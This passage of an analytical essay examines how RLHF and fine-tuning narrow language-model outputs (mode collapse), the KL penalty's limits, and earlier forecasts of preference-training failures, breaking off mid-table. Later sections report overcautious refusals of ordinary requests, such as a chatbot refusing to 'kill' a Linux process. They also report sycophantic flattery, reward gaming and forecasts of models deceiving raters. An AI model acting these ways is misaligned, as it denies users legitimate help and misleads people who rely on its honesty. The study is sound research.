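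A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL term deters a policy from "collapsing to a single mode". In an appendix, they printed samples from a policy that they had deliberately over-optimised against an early reward model, until its KL divergence from the starting model reached about 250. The samples summarise eight Reddit posts on subjects ranging from gymnastics to a broken fridge. All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and some form of the invented word "thoghtwise", and most end with a misspelled plea for help.

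Each summary still gave the rough gist of its post, so the policy hadn't ignored its prompts as completely as the one that wrote nonsense about sound. It used a template and filled in the details. The samples are evidence that the policy's summaries of different posts were similar, but they can't show how much its summaries of a single post would have varied. Stiennon and colleagues presented them as examples of low quality and didn't comment on their similarity.

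### The wedding parties

The best-known early example of mode collapse is a story about an OpenAI model that ended every text with a wedding party. A researcher writing as janus told it in the November 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, after hearing it from Paul Christiano, a co-author of both OpenAI papers.

While Christiano was at OpenAI, his team reportedly over-optimised a GPT model by accident against a reward for positive sentiment. The model apparently learned that nothing is more positive than a wedding party. The team tried only openings from a collection of fiction, and every continuation eventually arrived at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

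If the story is accurate, it matches mode collapse in a chatbot better than the gibberish does, because the text stayed fluent while its content became uniform. The story is plausible because Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment and used prompts from a collection of fiction. The accident may have happened during that project, although janus doesn't say so. The bug that produced explicit text had a similar result.

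The anecdote is weak evidence of foresight. Janus introduces it with "It was something like this", and gives no date, samples or training details. Nobody seems to have published it until about three weeks before ChatGPT's release, ten months after the January 2022 cut-off. By then, people were already discussing repetitive behaviour in OpenAI's models, and hindsight can make an old anecdote seem more significant. The anecdote supports the claim that some people at OpenAI had seen fluent collapse, but the case for foresight doesn't need it, since the 2019 and 2020 papers describe similar behaviour first-hand.

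### An alternative to maximising reward

Some researchers preferred to change the objective. In December 2020, *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa et al.) proposed specifying the desired distribution of outputs and then training a model to match it.

Korbak and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chatbot that must never swear. The target gives every reply containing a curse a probability of zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Suppose a model's four possible replies have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the third contains a curse. The target probabilities are then 50%, 37.5%, 0% and 12.5%, so a model that matched them would drop the third reply without concentrating on any one of the others.

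The method also measures distance from the target differently. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. RLHF with a KL penalty amounts to minimising KL(policy ‖ target), which averages over what the policy writes, while this method minimises KL(target ‖ policy), which averages over what the policy *should* write. Suppose the target gives two replies 50% each, and the policy always writes the first. KL(policy ‖ target) is only 0.69, because the missing reply never enters the average, but KL(target ‖ policy) is infinite. Both are zero when the policy matches the target, but the second penalises missing replies much more heavily.

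### Korbak, Perez and Buckley's argument

Korbak and colleagues gave the fullest theoretical account of the danger in May 2022. (They later revised the paper, and the revised text cites work from June and July of that year.)

They treat a language model as a probability distribution over whole texts. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the texts that the model produces. Any probability on a text with a lower reward keeps the average below the maximum, so the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. If several texts tie for the highest reward, it may divide its probability among them.

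Even with a perfect reward and training that covered every possible text, the optimum would still be a model that writes only the best one. Reward hacking and poor exploration can make the collapse worse, but fixing both wouldn't prevent it.

They support the theory with earlier reports of less fluent and less varied text after reward maximisation. The reports cover translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue, code generation, and attempts to reduce bias in language models. The oldest dates from 2017.

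With the KL penalty, the target is the original model's distribution reweighted by the reward, so any text the original model could write keeps a nonzero probability. Korbak and colleagues concluded that this is why models trained with the penalty stay fluent and varied. They pointed out that reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to collapse, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues works well even though it isn't reinforcement learning. They inferred that RLHF works because it stays close to a sensible target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward.

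They considered the objection that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one, so it might not matter if the model can't produce others. They replied that a full distribution lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, citing Kadavath and colleagues' work on calibration. They added that a model's most probable output is often poor, and that methods that use the whole distribution can improve on it. Their first reply links mode collapse to calibration loss, because if a policy puts all its probability on one answer, its probabilities can't reflect any doubt about that answer.

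### How much protection did the penalty promise?

The first half of the argument is a valid proof. The conclusion that the penalty preserves diversity is much less secure, because outputs can become less varied even when every text remains possible. How much variety remains depends on β.

The settings that Ziegler and colleagues published are enough to show this. They scaled their reward model so that its scores for the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write any of 1,000 summaries of an article, and that 999 of them get the same score while one scores higher. The optimal policy writes the best summary this often:

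| Lead of the best summary, in standard deviations | β = 0.1 (their news setting) | β = 0.03 (their Reddit setting) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 96% |
| 0.7 | 52% | Nearly 100% |
| 1.0 | 96% | Nearly 100% |

With β at 0.03, a reward lead of less than a third of a standard deviation is enough for one summary to displace the other 999 almost completely. Every summary is still possible, as Korbak and colleagues' argument requires, but a reader would almost never see any of the others. With β at 0.1, the same lead has little effect.

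Real policies stop short of the optimum, so these percentages are upper limits on the narrowing, and real summaries would have a range of scores. But the percentages show that the formula doesn't support a general claim about diversity. Korbak and colleagues didn't measure diversity, and they acknowledged that their theory gave little guidance on choosing training settings. One of those settings is β, on which their conclusion depends.

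### The warning and its limits

The main documents differ in what they can establish.

| Date | Source | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Jaques and colleagues | Specific prediction | Says that rewards alone don't encourage diversity, not that they will destroy it |
| July 2019 | Choshen and colleagues | Specific prediction for other text generators | No human feedback and no KL penalty |
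| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Prior observation | The worst collapse came without the penalty |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Specific prediction and prior observation | The over-optimised policy went far beyond normal training |
| May 2022 | Korbak and colleagues | Specific prediction | Too late for the January 2022 cut-off |
| November 2022 | *Mysteries of mode collapse* (the wedding parties) | Prior observation | Second-hand and undated |

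Four of the six came out before InstructGPT's release, so at all three cut-offs researchers had already specifically predicted that maximising reward would narrow a model's outputs. The warning also reached the people who needed it, since Ziegler and Stiennon co-wrote both OpenAI papers and their teams put the penalty into the objective partly to prevent collapse.

But these researchers predicted collapse only if there was no adequate safeguard. None of these papers predicted that an assistant trained with the usual KL penalty would give noticeably less varied answers than its base model, and Korbak and colleagues explicitly expected the penalty to maintain diversity. A developer who had read all the papers available in January 2022 would have known that collapse was a danger, but would also have had some reason to think the penalty had dealt with it.

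## Did the early warnings describe the collapse that users met?

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, published by janus in November 2022, is the best-known early account of mode collapse in a commercial language model, and it blamed RLHF. Most of the post concerns OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning, so the explanation was wrong for that model. Later experiments showed that RLHF does make answers less varied, but that supervised fine-tuning can reduce variety even more.

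### Bugs, random numbers and returning endings

Janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. When janus asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 replied that there is no one answer to this question, in almost the same words every time. It often assigned a probability above 99% to a single next token. "Are AIs real?" produced the same template.

Janus took the name "mode collapse" from research on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that often learns to produce only a few of the patterns in its training data. A later reviewer on the forum thought the post's biggest contribution was popularising the phrase.

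At first janus suspected that the fine-tuning data contained many even-handed replies to controversial questions and that the model was overusing them. But the same thing happened with text that was unlikely to resemble the data. When janus had the model continue a story about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot, written in the style of the anonymous forum 4chan, the narrator kept leaving when the story had barely started.

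The results for random numbers were even harder to explain by the data. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, its top number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. For the roll of a fair die, the model favoured the highest number. Janus got an even spread from it only with a prompt that imitated a Python programming session.

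Janus also edited the reply about bugs partway through and let the model continue at temperature zero. One edit added a sentence about people who mistake "mere shadows" for substance. The continuation made sense after the new sentence but ended with exactly the same words as the original reply, saying that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus called such endings attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperatures. Further edits did get one reply to end differently, concluding that bugs are probably real.

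### Why a higher temperature didn't help

Raising the model's temperature did not restore its variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, though it still followed the template until the first nonsensical word. If the model were only acting as if its temperature had been lowered, as some people told janus, raising it should have worked, much as a temperature of 2.5 had largely repaired the calibration of Anthropic's assistant.

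To see how both can happen, suppose the template's next token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%.

| Temperature | Template | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 91% | 7% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

Each nonsensical token stays very unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they gain far more probability than the sensible alternatives. Anthropic's test didn't have this problem, because someone scoring a multiple-choice question can compare only the probabilities of the lettered options.

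### The correction

By 19 November, janus had heard from several credible sources that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus added a correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse* and removed the words "due to RLHF" from its title. OpenAI soon documented the method it had used, called FeedME, which fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on answers from OpenAI's own models that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

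It was easy to assume, wrongly, that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. The InstructGPT paper described RLHF, OpenAI called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, and only a footnote mentioned a "slightly different" method. Over months, Janus told dozens of people about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody objected. Several commenters thought RLHF made sense as the cause because reinforcement learning lowers entropy. Janus admitted that RLHF had seemed a likely and satisfying explanation.

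The episode resembles Fischhoff's experiments, in which most students read a false outcome and still came to think it had been likely. Here, people found it natural that RLHF had caused a collapse in a model that had never been trained with RLHF. Their sense that the theory fit the collapse is therefore poor evidence that the theory had predicted it.

The warnings published between 2016 and May 2022 were about training a model to maximise a reward. OpenAI didn't train text-davinci-002 that way, so its behaviour can't confirm them. The post about that model also doesn't count as a prior observation for ChatGPT, which came out three weeks later, because OpenAI did train ChatGPT with RLHF.

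### Selection without a reward model

A weaker version of the claim holds, because keeping only top-rated answers also favours whatever labelers like. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways of answering a question, one of which is to hedge. Labelers give the top rating to 60% of hedged answers and 10% of the others. The developer keeps the top-rated answers, trains the model to reproduce them in the same proportions, and repeats this with the new model's answers.

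| Rounds of selection | Share of answers that hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 96% |

Each round of this supervised training multiplies an answer's probability by its chance of getting the top rating. One round gives the same result as the optimal RLHF policy when the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1, and three rounds give the same result as a β of one third. The theory of reward maximisation can therefore also be applied to this kind of training.

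It is unclear whether this happened to text-davinci-002. OpenAI took the rated answers from its other models, some of which may have been through RLHF. If so, text-davinci-002 could have copied a collapse caused by reinforcement learning. It could also have become narrow because the selected answers were alike, whichever models wrote them.

### A test on an RLHF model

OpenAI later released text-davinci-003, which it did train with RLHF. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with their shared base model, code-davinci-002.

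The RLHF model didn't collapse to 97. On another request for a random number, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models. The researchers considered this result weaker than they had hoped because text-davinci-002 didn't always answer with a number in the range. Across four prompts, two from janus and two new, they found that the base model didn't consistently have the highest entropy.

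They also tried the story about the chatbot's lawyer on davinci. In six of ten continuations the narrator left or announced that he was leaving, and three others got stuck repeating themselves. This suggests that leaving was a likely way to continue that story. But they ran davinci at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model favour its most likely continuations.

They didn't find the result surprising, because the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model's entropy close to that of the model it started from, and ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They conceded that their mathematical bound on the difference might be too loose to matter in practice. They added that the calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which came out before they posted, were an example of RLHF lowering entropy. They stood by the narrower claim that they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause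 more collapse than supervised fine-tuning.

So within five months, some people on the same forum had commented that RLHF would obviously lower entropy, and others had written in a post that, unsurprisingly, it hadn't. Both groups appealed to known theory, the first to the effect of the reward and the second to the effect of the penalty, but neither had an estimate of which effect would be larger.

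### Poems and jokes

One commenter rejected the test's conclusion because reinforcement learning has a long history of collapsing and needing special measures to prevent it. He also thought anyone who asked ChatGPT for more than a few poems could see the problem. When he spent an evening on Japanese waka, a short unrhymed form, text-davinci-002 varied its subjects easily, while everything text-davinci-003 wrote read like a greeting card. On poetry, the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, seemed less varied than text-davinci-002, the reverse of the result for random numbers.

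He suggested that the test had measured the wrong thing. Next-token entropy reflects choices of wording, and a model can vary its wording while always telling the same story. If a story contains 100 places where the model picks among four equally likely phrases, those choices amount to 200 bits of entropy, even if every version ends at a wedding party. He proposed comparing the meanings of whole texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. One of the researchers had already tried this and given up because the method gave large distances between similar completions.

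Other people measured ChatGPT's repetitiveness more simply in 2023. Researchers collected 1,008 jokes from it, and over 90% were the same 25 jokes. Others gave OpenAI's models 17 poems by Walt Whitman, who wrote in free verse, and asked for more in his style. Only about a quarter of the new poems departed from regular, rhyming stanzas. These tests leave little doubt that users of RLHF models met mode collapse, but they can't show which stage of training was responsible because they don't compare the models with earlier stages of their own training.

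### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF. They used the posts and about 64,000 human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, and the same β of 0.05.

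For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1 from the supervised model and 16 from the RLHF model. They measured diversity in three ways:

- **Wording:** how many distinct sequences of one to five words the summaries contain, adjusted for length.
- **Meaning:** how far apart the summaries' embeddings are on average.
- **Logic:** how often sentences from different summaries contradict each other rather than imply each other, as judged by another model.

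RLHF produced summaries with much less diversity in wording and meaning than supervised fine-tuning did. The two methods did not differ meaningfully in logical diversity, so the RLHF summaries were more alike but no more consistent about the facts.

Kirk and colleagues then took one summary of each post and measured how similar summaries of *different* posts were. RLHF reduced this diversity too, but only slightly. They also used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the supervised model. The chosen summaries of different posts were about as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's ordinary ones, or more so. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain why the RLHF summaries resembled one another, and something about training against the reward model added to the effect.

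The same models were better at the task. GPT-4, used as a stand-in for human judges, rated RLHF summaries higher than supervised ones, including on news articles that the training hadn't covered. A developer who looked only at ratings would have seen an improvement.

The evidence is weaker for chat. The researchers found no meaningful differences when they applied their measures to models that follow general instructions. They suspect the measures work only for short texts, and note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which can distort the comparison.

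According to the formula for the optimal policy, a larger β should keep the policy closer to the supervised model and so preserve more of its variety. In one case, though, raising β made the summaries of a given post *less* varied, and worse. The formula describes the end of ideal training, so it doesn't rule this out, but a developer who relied on it to preserve variety would have changed β in the wrong direction.

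### Which stage loses the variety?

Kirk and colleagues used the supervised model as their baseline, so they couldn't measure how much variety supervised training itself had removed. Researchers who did examine that stage have attributed the loss to different stages of training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished texts, and concludes that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

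The most detailed breakdown comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 of these models on 15 tasks. They followed two versions, Think and Instruct, which went through the same three stages with different data. The developers trained Think on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and Instruct on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

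The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a sum is right. The table shows how much the variety of meanings changed at each stage, as a share of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
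|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 points | −38 points |
| DPO | −4 points | −23 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 points | −5 points |
| Variety that remained | 38% | 34% |

Both versions lost about two thirds of their variety, and most of the loss came before any training on preferences. The stage at which it happened depended on the data. Think lost so much in the first stage that there was little left for DPO to remove. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved 93% of its variety, but the rewards didn't come from people's preferences, so this result is weak evidence about RLHF.

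Supervised training also raised variety in one case. The developers started the Instruct version from the supervised Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety. Training on the broader data recovered a median of 40% of that loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning in general has no built-in bias towards collapse, and can bring a model's variety closer to that of its training data whether it starts with more or less variety than the data. This is expected from log loss, since a model trained on similar examples learns to give similar answers.

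Karouzos and colleagues also found evidence for the commenter's suspicion about wording. In story writing, the finished models used more varied language than the base model but told more similar stories. The variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the variety of meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

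A base model's answers vary partly because it makes different mistakes, so losing some of that variety is harmless. The researchers therefore compared only the correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so the models were giving a narrower range of correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest of the drop came from making fewer mistakes.

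### Why the KL penalty wasn't enough

The penalty could restore none of the variety lost in supervised fine-tuning, because it only held the policy near the supervised model.

With a small β, it also protects little of the variety that remains. Dividing the formula for the optimal policy by itself for two answers, a and b, cancels the constant Z and leaves:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

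If two answers are equally likely at first, but one scores 0.1 higher and β is 0.02, the exponent is 0.1/0.02 = 5 and the odds in its favor become about 148 to 1. If their scores are equal, the odds stay even. Variety therefore survives only among answers whose scores differ by little more than β.

GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this that the objective itself causes collapse, whichever algorithm the developer uses. On the paper's project page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they list this exponential effect of small differences in reward as one of two problems. They write that with a β of 0.001, the optimal policy effectively has a single answer. Bai and colleagues used the same value for Anthropic's assistant in 2022, though their training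 stopped far short of the optimum.

The other problem is that equal rewards preserve any existing imbalance. If one of two equally good answers starts out 99 times as likely as the other, it stays 99 times as likely.

GX-Chen et al. propose fixing this by raising the reward for good answers that start out unlikely. In the 99-to-1 case, with β at 0.02, adding 0.02 × log 99, or about 0.09, to the rarer answer's reward would make the optimal policy give both answers equally often. They report that the method increased variety without lowering quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

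The formula also shows how RLHF could produce a favourite random number, even if no labeler prefers that number. A reward model scores one reply at a time, so if every number gets the same score, a policy that always outputs 97 gets the same reward as one that picks uniformly at random. But a neural network is unlikely to score 101 different replies identically. If β is 0.02 and one number happens to score 0.11 above the rest, a policy that started out picking evenly will end up picking that number 71% of the time.

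Other researchers still draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every answer a nonzero probability, and infers that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Korbak and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion in 2022. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be very small. At odds of 148 to 1, a user would see the less likely answer about once in 150 attempts.

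Finally, a real network may be unable to reach the best policy and so learn a different one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this for rewards that only record whether an answer is right or wrong. Suppose the network can learn only one of two policies. The varied one is right 95% of the time at a KL divergence of 1, and the narrow one is right 99% of the time at a divergence of 4.

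| β | Varied policy: reward minus penalty | Narrow policy: reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

With the smaller β, the narrow policy scores higher because it is slightly more reliable, even though an ideal policy could be both varied and always right. The paper's prediction is qualitative, and how often this matters in practice is an open question.

### Do raters prefer typical text?

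In the cases so far, equally good answers have had equal scores except by accident. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that raters themselves make the scores unequal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports their finding that annotators tend to favour answers with a higher probability under a base model, even when the answers are equally correct. They called this typicality bias.

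It works on top of the exponential effect. Suppose the score of an answer is its quality plus a small bonus for typicality, α · log π₀(y). The optimal policy is then:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( quality/β )

If the starting model tells one of two equally good jokes 80% of the time and the other 20%, the optimal policy without the bonus keeps those shares. With α at 0.04 and β at 0.02, the power is 3, and the more typical joke's share rises to 98%. The bias would be hard to notice, since raters with this α would choose the more typical joke only 51.4% of the time.

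Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove typicality bias, because a reward model that captures people's preferences perfectly also captures their preference for typical text. Length bias also comes from raters and grows in training, but it is easier to notice. A developer can count the words in a single answer, but has to compare an answer with many others to see that it is typical.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The handbook claims that this restores variety. If it does, the model can still produce the less typical jokes. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the collapse on their own. But they tested removing the written reasoning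 before an answer, which is very different from asking for several answers at once.

### What someone could have derived by 2022

The explanations differ in how much they needed beyond what researchers had published by January 2022.

| Explanation | What it needed | Derivable by January 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| A small β turns small differences in score into large odds | The formula and settings that Ziegler and colleagues published in 2019 | Yes |
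| Equal scores preserve an existing imbalance | The same formula | Yes |
| Selecting top-rated answers narrows a model | Basic probability | Yes, but outsiders didn't know that OpenAI used this method |
| The penalty preserves narrowing from supervised training | The 2020 objective, and demonstrations that were alike | Only with knowledge of the data |
| A limited network settles for a narrow policy | A comparison of the policies it can reach | Only as a possibility |
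| Raters prefer typical text | Evidence about raters | No, unless someone had already measured it |

So the mode collapse that users of RLHF models met could have been derived from what was known at the strictest cut-off, even for training with a KL penalty, although the published warnings were about training without one.

OpenAI could have confirmed the derivation with an experiment more than a year before it released InstructGPT, by sampling 16 summaries per post from its own models and measuring the loss of variety. In 2020 it had published the comparisons and the β that Kirk and colleagues later used, and methods for counting distinct word sequences and comparing embeddings already existed.

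## What else was preference training expected to break, and did it?

Before ChatGPT came out, researchers also worried that preference training would make models worse at ordinary tasks, or lead them to write nonsense that scored well, flatter people, or deceive them. How those forecasts turned out affects how much credit the successful ones deserve.

Two of the main sources date from late 2021. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a blog post from 21 September, Cotra described how training on human approval could produce dangerous models. In December, Askell, Bai and colleagues asked in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* whether making a model helpful, honest and harmless would also make it less capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* followed in September 2022, less than three months before ChatGPT. The table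 also includes two expectations from papers that reported training experiments.

| Expected failure | Source and date | Wording in brief | Grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of ability | Askell and colleagues, December 2021 | Aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones | General warning | Partly came true, and developers fixed most of it |
| High-scoring nonsense | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Without the KL penalty, the policy writes gibberish | Prior observation | Common in experiments, apparently rare in products |
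| Unhelpful caution | Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Too much focus on avoiding harm gives "safe" answers that don't help | Specific prediction, too late for January 2022 | Came true in 2023 |
| Flattery | Cotra, September 2021 | Models single-mindedly pursue human approval | General warning | Came true, but preference training may not be the main cause |
| Deceiving raters | Cotra, September 2021; *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, September 2022 | Models lie, hide bad news and knowingly game the reward | Specific prediction about more capable models | Early chatbots can't settle it |

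### The alignment tax

Askell and colleagues described a general concern that alignment would lower performance, which would be a kind of "tax". They didn't name a task where this would happen, so almost any decline would fit, and this counts only as a general warning.

Their own test was mild because they put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of each question instead of training on preferences. Small models wrote worse Python programs with this prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better ones. They cautioned that more intensive methods might still hurt performance.

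Three months later, Ouyang and colleagues reported such a cost for InstructGPT, which is why they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning stage. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included solved examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning about numbers) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
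| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining text recovered most of the loss on these tests, but much less of the loss on DROP when the prompt had no solved examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, RLHF alone lowered this to 13.1, and adding pretraining text raised it only to 15.2. Supervised fine-tuning had already lowered the score to 15.8, so reinforcement learning caused little of the loss.

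Raising β, the weight on the penalty, to 100 times its default didn't solve the problem in a smaller model. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts. Those prompts came from customers and rarely resembled these tests, while pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF as a remedy also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. On one version of the test, 94% of answers were true after RLHF alone and 61% after RLHF with pretraining text. With another prompt, the figures were 76% and 71%. Ouyang and colleagues warned that adding pretraining text could bring back unwanted behaviour found in it.

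In April 2022, Bai and colleagues found that preference training severely hurt the performance of small models but improved that of large ones. Their 13- and 52-billion-parameter assistants did better than the base models on tests when the prompt included no solved examples, and about as well when it did. Asked whether alignment training harms capabilities, they answered with "an almost-categorical no", at least for large models.

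Researchers still use the term "alignment tax". *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applies it to a model's trouble with a multi-turn conversation about a logic puzzle, though a single case is weak evidence. The larger worry was that a high alignment tax would lead developers to choose unaligned models. That didn't happen with RLHF, which made models more useful to the people paying for them.

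### Why users rarely saw nonsense

In OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 experiments, policies trained too hard against a reward model wrote gibberish or repeated misspelled phrases. Developers of the major released assistants used the same general method, but none of those assistants seems to have become known for this.

The KL penalty can strongly discourage nonsense. Suppose the starting model gives each token of an ordinary 24-token continuation a probability of 1 in 20, and each token of a nonsensical one of the same length a probability of 1 in 100,000. The log-probabilities of the two texts then differ by 24 × log 5,000, or about 204. Under the optimal policy, the nonsense becomes as likely as the ordinary text only if its reward is higher by about 204β.

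| β | Reward lead the nonsense needs | Share of people who would have to prefer it, according to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.2 | 99.996% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 55% |

With the smaller value, which Bai and colleagues used, the penalty offers little protection at the optimum, so a developer has to stop training well before reaching it.

Bai and colleagues tested a way to tell when to stop training. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust.

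This test can detect a quirk of one reward model, such as a high score for an odd string of words, but not a bias that raters share, because both halves of the data contain it. Fluent answers that raters like too much can pass the test, and a person reading samples may not notice anything wrong either.

### Hedging and refusals

InstructGPT had a habit of fluent hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about what one doesn't know. They suspected that labelers had therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

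This explanation dates from March 2022, after the behaviour was observed, so it isn't a prediction about InstructGPT. It counts as a prior observation if the cut-off is ChatGPT's release.

Bai and colleagues described a related problem in April 2022. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained mostly on harmlessness judgments could therefore give safe but useless answers. They expected mixing the two kinds of data to solve this, and it worked well for their reward models.

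Several prominent models in 2023 were nevertheless too cautious. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes complaints about "too much RLHF", especially in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. In one typical example, a user asks how to kill (stop) a Linux process, and the assistant refuses to help harm processes "or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave a similar refusal later that year.

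Lambert thinks it's inaccurate to blame the training method for these refusals. Developers decided what the models should refuse. System prompts (hidden instructions from developers) and separate safety filters also affected what users saw. He adds that such refusals have become less prominent. Bai and colleagues were right about the failure, but it depended on what developers asked for as well as on RLHF.

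### Flattery

Cotra's 2021 forecast looks more specific than it was because researchers now use *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to flatter users or adopt their opinions. She used "Sycophant" for one kind of dangerous model, such as a financial adviser that puts clients into Ponzi schemes because the returns look good, or a biotechnology model that secretly releases pathogens so that it can quickly develop the cures. Such models would go to great lengths to win approval, while a chatbot that praises a bad poem or agrees with a user's politics is doing something much simpler.

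Her reasoning does apply to both. Human evaluators sometimes approve of bad behaviour that looks good, and training then encourages it. But she didn't say that an assistant would repeat a user's opinions, so her post is only a general warning about that.

Perez and colleagues published the first well-known measurement of sycophancy in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) summarises their findings that pretrained models were already sycophantic, that the tendency could worsen with size, and that RLHF didn't cure it and sometimes made it stronger. Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how much of the sycophancy RLHF had caused.

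Researchers later found a possible cause of sycophancy in the preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes a regression that predicted people's choices from 23 features of the answers. It was right 71.3% of the time on new data, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs.

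That regression used Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which Bai and colleagues released in April 2022. Someone could therefore have found this preference seven months before ChatGPT came out, though not before InstructGPT.

People's preference for validating answers may be fairly limited. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares three sets of human judgments and finds that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

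In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that it became unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Flattery clearly reached a product, but this case doesn't establish how much preference training usually contributes to it.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. One of their measures was how often a model sided with an opinion the user had stated:

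| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
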